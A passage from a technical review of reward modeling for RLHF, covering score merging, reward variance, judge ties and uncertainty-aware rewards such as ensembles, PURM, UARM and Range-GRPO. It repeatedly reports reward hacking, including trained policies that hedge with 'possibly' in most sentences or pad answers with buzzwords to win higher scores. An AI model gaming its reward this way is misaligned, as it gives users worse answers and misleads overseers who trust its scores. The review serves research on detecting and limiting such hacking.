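Rounding each score to the nearest level makes both measures perfect. A tolerance fails because two responses on the same level can score almost a full unit apart, while two on different levels can score almost the same, so you can't tell from the gap whether their levels match. Rounding works because it uses additional information, the positions of the levels. With normally distributed errors, some scores fall closer to the wrong level, so rounding is no longer perfect. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that for two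 levels it still gives a higher average than any tolerance below one level, but the advantage can be about one percentage point or less.

### Merging scores with Monte Carlo dropout

In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores belong together. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same response several times while randomly switching off a small share of the network's internal units. The variation between the scores serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Other methods use such estimates to lower or reweight uncertain rewards, but here they only help decide which scores to merge:

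1. The reward model scores each response four times with 2% dropout.
2. For every pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other.
3. It groups the responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold $p^*$ for every pair in a cluster.
4. It replaces the scores with whole numbers that give the rank of each cluster.

This requires no new training of the reward model and makes GRPO take about 15% longer.

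The team tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 that includes prompts with several correct answers. They counted two scores as tied if the gap between them was at most 10% of the spread in that prompt's scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, merged | Specificity, raw | Specificity, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
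| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Merging raised the average of the two measures for every model. But that average weights the measures equally, and a developer who cares more about catching wrong answers might not accept GRM's 14-point loss in discriminative ability.

The dropout estimate may contribute little. Clustering requires an estimate of how far apart the scores of equally good responses tend to be, whereas dropout measures how much a score changes when part of the network is missing. A reward model with a stable bias towards famous tennis players can score equally good responses differently, even if each score barely changes under dropout. Taking 12 dropout samples instead of 3 also made almost no difference. The clusters probably depend largely on $\Delta$ and $p^*$, which the team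 chose using 13 handwritten prompts.

Clustering also cannot repair scores that are in the wrong order. With $\Delta$ set to 10, as the team chose for Skywork V1, the answers naming the two men's doubles champions, which scored −15.4 and −19.3, would probably share a cluster with the two wrong answers, which scored −18.8 and −21.9. GRPO would then discourage all four equally.

### What merging did to policies

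To test whether merging prevents reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs contrasted a response that followed the prompt's instructions with one that didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, but the label favored the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These flawed pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another.

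With 20% flawed pairs, policies trained on the raw scores at first became more accurate, then got worse as they learned to hedge. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the policy answered that it was a casino, possibly a nightclub or a bar, but most likely a casino. By step 112 it was using "possibly" in most of its sentences. Training on merged scores led to much less hedging and a stable answer, a casino. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% flawed pairs but failed badly with 20%.

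The experiment shows that merging can limit the effect of such a flaw, but a developer who knows which pairs are equally correct could label them as ties instead. As Thornley and colleagues argued, this would directly reduce the weight on hedging. Merging is more useful when the developer doesn't know what the superficial feature is.

A more realistic test used the four existing reward models. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from instruction-following and mathematics datasets and half from real conversations. They then tested it on IFEval (precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). Two strengths of KL penalty made 24 comparisons between raw and merged scores. Merging was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and level in 14. These are the average MATH scores over three runs:

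| Reward model | Raw, weak KL penalty | Merged, weak KL penalty | Raw, strong KL penalty | Merged, strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 47.2. Merging helped most in the three cases where training on raw scores had pushed the policy below that score. In the other five, it raised the score by 0.5 to 1.6 points in three cases and lowered it in two. Merging therefore seems to protect against bad reward models more than it helps the policy learn from good ones.

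The absence of losses is not very reassuring either. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average was 18 points lower with merging because one run collapsed and began answering the example questions in the prompt instead of the real one. The comparison still counted as showing no difference because the standard deviation was 28. Some runs on raw scores failed in the same way, so merging may not have been the cause, but three runs are too few to tell.

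All the policy training also used GRPO, so some of the benefit might be available more cheaply by not dividing by the standard deviation.

### Does quality come in levels?

The theory assumes a finite number of quality levels. Viswanathan and colleagues justify this by noting that people can perceive only limited differences, but that does not imply that quality comes in levels. A judge may be unable to distinguish $A$ from $B$ or $B$ from $C$ and still see that $A$ is better than $C$, as Rao and Kupper's threshold model allows. Discrete levels would rule this out, because $A$ and $B$ would share a level, $B$ and $C$ would share a level, and so $A$ and $C$ would too.

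Clustering has to split such a chain somewhere. Suppose three responses score 0, 6 and 12, and scores less than 10 apart count as equal. The middle response is equally close to the other two, but clustering must group it with one and place it a full level above or below the other. If it is grouped with the lower one, its GRPO advantage falls from 0 to −0.71.

Levels are most plausible when an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics. All three benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they suit the method. The team also trained on ordinary conversations but reported no test of the policy's conversational quality.

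The theory also assumes that score differences within a level are smaller than the distance between levels. The Wimbledon example violates this, since Skywork V1 scored one wrong answer above a correct one. A superficial feature can also have a large effect on the score even if few training pairs reward it. If labelers always prefer the hedged response when two responses are equally correct, no contradictory labels limit the score gap between them.

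### The case for more variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the main theoretical reason to be wary of equal scores. They prove that a policy learns slowly if the reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them all correctly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least

$$t \ge \frac{c}{\mathrm{Var}(r)^{1/3}}$$

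where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of rewards among the initial policy's responses, averaged over prompts, and $c$ depends on factors such as the desired improvement and the KL penalty. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove that, for a simplified policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be an arbitrarily slower teacher than one that is almost completely inaccurate.

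To test this, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They also compressed the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly when trained on this compressed model than on imitators that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one imitator even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

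After one epoch, the correlation between the reward model's variance and the improvement in true reward was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imitators and could fall because of reward hacking. Variance therefore sped up learning, and accuracy helped determine how long further training remained useful.

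The theorem concerns ordinary policy gradients, in which smaller reward differences produce smaller updates. Under GRPO, the objection applies mainly to groups whose scores are all equal, and merging creates more of these groups.

*MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the variance of its rewards. But this improvement is in measured reward, which includes any gains from hacking. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in measured reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

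### Ties that hide a difference

Coarse scores can also hide differences that the judge can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference scores used to check the judge were equal for only 16% of pairs.

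When the judge had to select the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing that some prompts had better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

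Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly. Accuracy, with ties counted as half right, rose from 60.5% under separate scoring to 80.6%. The judge could still declare a tie, but did so for only 3.9% of the pairs, compared with 59.8% under separate scoring. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs that had tied under separate scoring but had different reference scores. Most of these ties therefore came from the scoring format, not from equal quality or the judge's inability to see a difference. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which inflated the overall results, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four responses.

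The study concerns selection, where oversensitivity matters less than in training. If two responses are equally good, best-of-N loses nothing by picking one for its style. A false tie is harmful because the developer may miss the better response. In training, the effect of a consistent preference for one style accumulates over thousands of updates, while a false tie on one prompt may do little harm if the policy can learn the same lesson from another.

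But false ties can waste much of a training run if they are common. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments on film recommendations, the usual method rewards a list only for titles that one randomly chosen person named. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same score. Counting titles that anyone had named reduced this to 12%. Across ten settings, training with this change took 25% to 53% as many steps to match the old method's performance at 2,000 steps. The change also removed the randomness of choosing one person, so fewer ties may explain only part of the gain.

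### Useful and useless variance

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest a reconciliation with Razin and colleagues. Variance between responses of different quality helps the policy, while variance between equally good responses harms it. The total is the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big)}_{\text{between levels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u)\big]}_{\text{within levels}}$$

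In the Wimbledon table, less than a fifth of the variance in ArmoRM's scores lies between right and wrong answers.

The balance also changes during training. Take the earlier model in which scores equal the quality level plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5, and suppose responses are either right or wrong, one level apart:

| Share of responses that are right | Variance between levels | Variance within levels | Within-level share |
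|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.083 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.083 | 100% |

This reward model never scores a wrong answer above a right one. Yet once the policy reliably answers a prompt correctly, its answers differ only superficially, and GRPO scales up the resulting score differences until they count as much as differences in correctness. This could explain why the policies in the hedging experiment first became more accurate and then got worse. It also suggests that merging matters most late in training and on easy prompts, where Tang and colleagues found the most ties.

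Between-level variance does not always help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre responses if the policy is more likely to write them than excellent ones. Scoring the mediocre responses as low as bad ones can then speed up learning. In the paper's experiments on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding partly correct responses could be harmful when the policy was noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

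They also find that errors on responses with below-average rewards usually do little harm, because training already makes those responses less likely. A reward model that scores Sock above Hingis should therefore do little harm, as long as both score low. Specificity counts such a pair as heavily as a pair of correct answers, so it is an imperfect guide to the harm oversensitivity does in training.

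### Can anyone tell the two apart?

When a program can check the answers, the two kinds of variance are easy to separate, but a developer then has less need for a reward model. When no program can check them, clustering uses the size of the gap between scores as a proxy for a difference in quality. This proxy is imperfect because a small gap can reflect a real difference in quality, while a large one can come from superficial features.

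The distinction may be hardest to draw among good responses, which make up most of a well-trained policy's output. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing evaluators judge proposals for machine learning research. Most types of evaluator could separate strongly rejected conference submissions from other rejected ones, but struggled with finer differences among the better ideas. General reward models were close to chance at picking the accepted submission from a pair, and the best of 23 existing evaluators got 62.8% right. The paper's own reward model, trained for the task, reached 67.8%. Merging the weaker evaluators' scores would have accurately reflected their inability to tell the proposals apart, but it would also have erased some differences that a reward model could learn.

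A developer can check whether clusters are too broad by asking independent judges to compare pairs of responses from the same cluster directly, with a tie option. If the judges often agree on a winner, the clusters probably are too broad. But the judges may share a superficial taste, so the developer still has to decide which features count as quality. In the hedging experiment, "possibly" was superficial because the researchers defined it that way, but in a medical answer, the same word might make one response better than another.

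## Uncertainty: attaching an error estimate to the reward

Merging nearby scores discards the gaps between them. A developer can instead keep the scores and attach an error estimate to each, so that a response gets 1.2 ± 0.4 rather than 1.2. Training can then rely less on the scores most likely to be wrong. Several methods produce such estimates, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### Two ways to reach 50%

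Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's training and could be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgments themselves, so it would remain even with more data of the same kind. A reward model trained on thousands of requests for random numbers should predict a 50% chance that "4" beats "7", and more votes won't change that. A reward model trained on almost no Finnish may also predict 50% for the two translations of the rental contract. But if it were trained on a few hundred similar pairs labeled by people who read Finnish, its prediction might move to 95% or 5%.

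*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two. Many settings $\theta$ of a model's parameters fit the training data about equally well. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that $A$ wins under one such setting, the variance of the verdict (1 if $A$ wins, 0 if $B$ wins) is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1 - p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

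| Pair | What the plausible models predict | Average | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random numbers | All predict 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two Finnish translations | Half predict 95%, half predict 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The two parts add up to 0.25 whenever the average is 50%, so the win probability can't show which part is present. To find out, a developer needs to know how much the plausible models differ. An ordinary reward model is only one of those models, so it might give one translation a 95% chance of winning with no sign that an equally good model would give it 5%.

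The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on who supplies the labels. If annotators who can't read Finnish guess which Finnish response is better, collecting more of their votes won't move the prediction from 50%. The reward model's uncertainty is then aleatoric, even though it comes from the annotators' ignorance.

### Ensembles

The most common estimator is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random initial parameters. The mean of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Every member should learn a gap near zero for the random numbers, but the members may extrapolate differently on the Finnish contract because they have few relevant comparisons to learn from. Their disagreement therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty.

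Training an ensemble of large reward models is expensive, so developers often train one network with several small scoring layers on top or several sets of small add-on weights called LoRA adapters. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single model.

Comparisons determine only differences in score, so an ensemble can look uncertain even when its members agree completely about a preference. If one of two members scores two responses 1.3 and 1.1 and the other scores them 6.3 and 6.1, the standard deviation of each response's score is 3.5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centered on zero. It adds another that keeps each scoring layer close to its random starting point, so that the layers don't all converge on the same answer.

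### Distance from the training data

A Bayesian linear head needs only one network. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Instead of a single best set of weights, the method keeps a distribution over the weights that fit the data. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the standard deviation of a score is

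$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z} \qquad\qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the winner and the loser, and $\lambda$ reflects how tightly the weights cluster around zero before training.

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for tone and one for Finnish grammar. A hundred training pairs differ by one unit in tone, and only one pair differs by one unit in grammar. With $\lambda = 1$, a response one unit along the tone coordinate has a deviation of 0.10, and one unit along the grammar coordinate gives 0.71. This estimate is purely epistemic. Swapping a winner and a loser doesn't change $H$, so a hundred unanimous verdicts and a hundred coin flips give the same deviation.

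A Gaussian-process head extends the idea by measuring how similar a new embedding is to the training examples. If similarity is based on distance, uncertainty rises as a response moves away from those examples, then levels off. The Bayesian linear head is a special case whose uncertainty depends more on how unfamiliar the embedding's direction is than on its distance. Both heads depend on the embedding, so if the network gives a new kind of flattery nearly the same embedding as a good answer, they will treat it as familiar.

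### Rewards with a variance of their own

Other reward models output a mean and a variance for each response. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues does this, but it relies on explicit ratings. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, needs only comparisons. It assumes that each reward varies normally around its mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over that variation:

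$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d)\big], \qquad d \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2\big)$$

A reward gap of 2 normally means an 88% chance of winning. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the chance falls to about 72%. The model can therefore lower its loss on contradictory labels by raising the variance, so the variance mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the training labels. The uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. It was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese than on ordinary chat. These results are encouraging, but the training loss doesn't require the variance to be high on unfamiliar text.

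PURM measures uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than by the variance itself, on the grounds that a given variance matters less when the means are far apart. If all standard deviations equal 1, the overlap between two responses falls from 1 when their means are equal to 0.14 when their means are four points apart. A response with an absurdly high score therefore gets a very low uncertainty, even though it may be the clearest case of reward hacking.

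Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to model both kinds of uncertainty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They represent a response with a few active factors, such as aspects of its content, and multiply these by weights that all responses share. Randomness in the factors represents aleatoric uncertainty, and randomness in the shared weights represents epistemic uncertainty.

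### Why comparisons may not identify the variance

A win rate of 72% could come from a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, or from a gap of 0.94 with no variance at all. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyze this problem for a model in which all the randomness is normal:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

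Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the size of the variance. Since people normally compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt could even have its own scale. If two means are equal, the win rate is 50% whatever the standard deviations are.

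Their remedy is to collect two coarse labels for individual responses, called anchors, which record whether a response exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. These amount to rating it bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad\qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

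Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time, respectively. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1. If it exceeded the lower threshold 97.7% of the time instead, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 0.5. One threshold would not be enough, because it gives only one equation for two unknowns.

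In the experiments, the anchors came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge. With anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% without anchors and 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2% versus 59.3%). None of the competing models received the extra labels, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from imitating a stronger judge. The judge's labels can fix the scale of the variance, but they don't replace labels from a panel of people, because the variance may partly reflect how hard the judge's scores are to predict.

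### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called UARM. UARM's reward model predicts quantiles of a response's rating, for instance eleven numbers that divide the likely ratings into ten equally probable slices. The middle quantile serves as the reward.

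Nine neighboring slices should be enough for a 90% interval, so UARM chooses the narrowest block of nine. It then checks the intervals against held-out ratings. If nine slices contain only 85% of those ratings, it uses all ten. This step needs numerical ratings because a comparison doesn't show what either response's reward should have been.

The resulting width combines both kinds of uncertainty. The 90% guarantee is an average over responses like those in the held-out data, so coverage could be 99% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for individual responses too, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones.

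### Which estimates are accurate and calibrated

*RewardUQ* compared four estimators: an ensemble of small scoring layers, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a DPO-trained model with dropout, and the Bayesian linear head. It trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals around the two scores didn't overlap. The main ranking rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones.

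The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of scoring layers after training on UltraFeedback. The starting network mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both leave the network frozen, and they did much better when it was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. With a general model, they fell behind the two methods that train more than a scoring layer. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

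A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it predicts a 70% chance of winning, the favored response wins about 70% of the time. All four methods were similarly calibrated, with an average error below ten percentage points. The error of the upper and lower bounds was below one point, but this test is lenient. It penalizes bounds only when they exclude the observed win rate, so a method that always gave an interval from 0% to 100% would have no error.

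*RewardUQ* did not test variance heads, conformal intervals or distance-based Gaussian processes. Pan and colleagues compared UARM with ensembles and dropout, evaluating each method on the half of the test responses where its confidence was highest. On HelpSteer, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings on its half, compared with 40% for an ensemble, 37% for dropout and 36% for a random half. On UltraFeedback the figures, in the same order, were 79%, 63%, 61% and 56%. Because both the predictions and the selected responses differed between methods, a higher figure could reflect more accurate scores, better estimates of where the scores are wrong, or both.

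### The pessimistic reward

Most proposals use the estimate for pessimism, which means lowering a reward in proportion to its uncertainty. They do this because training favors responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a hundred responses are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest score will be about 1.0 too high on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be only about 0.25 too high.

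Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a size for the penalty. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution $p$ and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

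To solve this, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

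If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expectation is $\exp\big(-\mu/\beta + s^2/(2\beta^2)\big)$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The table applies this to two responses.

| $\beta$ | $A$: mean 1.2, deviation 0.4 | $B$: mean 1.0, deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.995 |

$B$ has a higher pessimistic reward than $A$ whenever $\beta$ is below 0.375. Under the usual objective, the ideal policy multiplies a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$, training on the means would multiply the odds of $A$ over $B$ by 2.7, while training on the pessimistic rewards would multiply them by 0.42.

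In this formula, $\beta$ is also the weight of the KL penalty on the policy. A developer who lets the policy drift further automatically gets more pessimism, which is a sensible default. But the penalty on the adversary and the penalty on drift are different, and Hahami and colleagues equate them for simplicity. They also show that treating high reward as evidence to condition on gives $\mu + s^2/(2\beta)$ instead, so that uncertainty raises the reward. The choice between the two formulas can't be made on mathematical grounds, and the case for pessimism rests on the danger of reward hacking.

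The formula also requires a variance of the right size. Halving all the means and deviations in the example would leave every win probability in Fang and colleagues' model unchanged. But at $\beta = 0.2$, $A$ would get 0.50 and $B$ 0.49, so $A$ would be ahead again. Comparisons therefore can't identify the scale of the variance, though that scale can change which response the policy learns to write.

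With an ensemble, the general formula includes three rules that Coste and colleagues proposed earlier. A very large $\beta$ gives the members' average score, a very small one gives the lowest score, and the normal approximation gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. The approximation can be very inaccurate when the members' scores form separate clusters. Suppose eight members score a response 1 and two score it 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.16, but the approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error in the variance is 71%, so a penalty that should be 0.4 could easily be estimated as 0.1 or 0.7.

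### Rescaling and reversing GRPO advantages

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a penalty that is the same for every response in a group has no effect. If the reward model's error estimate is equally large for every answer to a Finnish prompt, penalizing uncertainty won't weaken the update.

UARM changes the advantages instead. It converts the width of each interval into a noise deviation $s_i$ and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, with zero as the minimum. The remainder, $v$, is its estimate of how much the responses really differ. With $\bar r$ as the group's mean reward, the advantage becomes

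$$A_i = \frac{v}{v + s_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{v}}$$

When every response has the same noise, this is the GRPO advantage multiplied by the square root of the share of the variance that is real rather than noise. If only a quarter of the variance is real, the advantages are half as large. This helps keep GRPO from enlarging meaningless gaps.

It works less well when the noise is uneven. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user wants a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the mean score of the four answers is 9. Suppose the padded answer has a noise deviation of 12 and the other three each have a deviation of 1.

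| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage | UARM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 8 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Padded | 20 | 1.66 | 0.19 |

UARM removes most of the reward for padding. But the padded answer still raises the group's mean, so the concise answer's advantage is still negative, and more so than before. The published formula for converting an interval to noise also seems to contain an error. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 instead of half the width, which for a normal distribution gives twice the correct standard deviation.

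UARM can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one because it only multiplies the advantage by a positive number. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) designed *Range-GRPO* to remove this limitation. It compares the responses in a group pair by pair and gives less weight to pairs with wide intervals. If $c_i$ is the midpoint of an interval and $h_i$ is half its width,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

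where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the intervals widen. If all the intervals have zero width, this is the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The paper illustrates the method with three responses and $\lambda = 1$:

| Interval | Midpoint | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Range-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
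| 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The response with a midpoint of 0.53 loses to an uncertain rival and beats a certain one. The loss counts for less, so the response's advantage changes from negative to positive. This change is correct here because the uncertain rival's score is too high, but it would be wrong if the rival's true reward were above 0.72. The new advantage is also tiny, as in an example from the paper's training logs, where a correct answer's advantage changes from about −0.002 to 0.003. Reversals are most likely for responses near the group average, which have little effect on the policy whether their advantage is positive or negative.

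### What the experiments show about reward hacking

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they tested only how well it predicts ratings. They leave training a policy to future work.

Lee and colleagues did train policies with UARM's advantages. In a toy task, a small language model had to pick the best of ten words by a rule it had never seen. Over three runs, the model trained with Range-GRPO picked the right word 39.4% of the time on average, compared with 31.8% for the best method based on a single number per interval and 20.4% for UARM. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 7.7, 14.1 and 3.6 points respectively.

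In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 1,024 mathematics prompts with answers and 1,024 general-knowledge prompts without answers. Range-GRPO derived its reward intervals for the prompts without answers from an LLM judge's assessments, while UARM used a quantile reward model.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| TraPO, which selects reliable unlabeled prompts | 40.6% | 52.9% |
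| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Training with all the answers | 41.9% | 57.8% |

These are single runs, and they measure reward hacking only indirectly, since a policy that learned to get high scores from the judge with wrong answers would lose accuracy. The team also kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, so the table would not show if a policy began to hack the reward after that checkpoint.

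Sun and colleagues tested for hacking more directly. They split their preference data in half, trained PURM and the reward models they compared it with on one half, and trained a separate reward model on the other half to stand in for the true reward. They then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. With an ordinary reward model, the stand-in reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. A five-member ensemble delayed the fall slightly, and PURM with an uncertainty penalty delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. But the stand-in was trained on the same kind of data as the models it was used to check. If the annotators in both halves favored long answers, a policy could exploit that preference without lowering the stand-in reward.

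Fang and colleagues scored their results with UltraRM, an independent 13-billion-parameter reward model. Under PPO, policies trained with their anchored models kept improving or held steady, while policies trained with the unanchored variance model soon degraded, as did those trained with a Bradley–Terry model fit to majority votes. Adding a variance output therefore doesn't prevent degradation by itself. In best-of-N selection, penalizing high-variance responses improved the results as scored by UltraRM.

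*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents when the agent discounted rewards on which either its ensemble or its annotators disagreed. However, the tasks were grid worlds and simulated robots, and the annotators were simulated too. The method assumes that the error in a reward is bounded by an increasing function of the uncertainty, and much of the debate about pessimism is about whether that holds for language models.

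### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus a shared error and an individual error. Averaging many members removes most of the individual errors but none of the shared one, and the standard deviation across members measures only the individual errors. If every member favors famous tennis players, the ensemble will rate Djokovic a better answer than Farah and report low uncertainty.

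Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for PPO and best-of-N, but in the words of their title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensemble members can share failure modes, and that using the lowest score can work less well than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

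Developers can reply that a delay is still useful, because it lets them train for longer before stopping. They can also make the ensemble's members differ more by using different base models or annotators. An ensemble of scoring layers on one frozen network offers the least variety, because no layer can use information that the network has discarded. But different base models won't help with a bias in the labels, since every accurate model of those labels will learn it. That bias calls for better labels, such as the ties between equally good responses that Thornley and colleagues proposed.

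### Calibration on a moving target

Calibration on held-out data is weak evidence of calibration on responses that the policy learns to write later. The conformal guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but training the policy changes that distribution by design. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make UARM unreliable.

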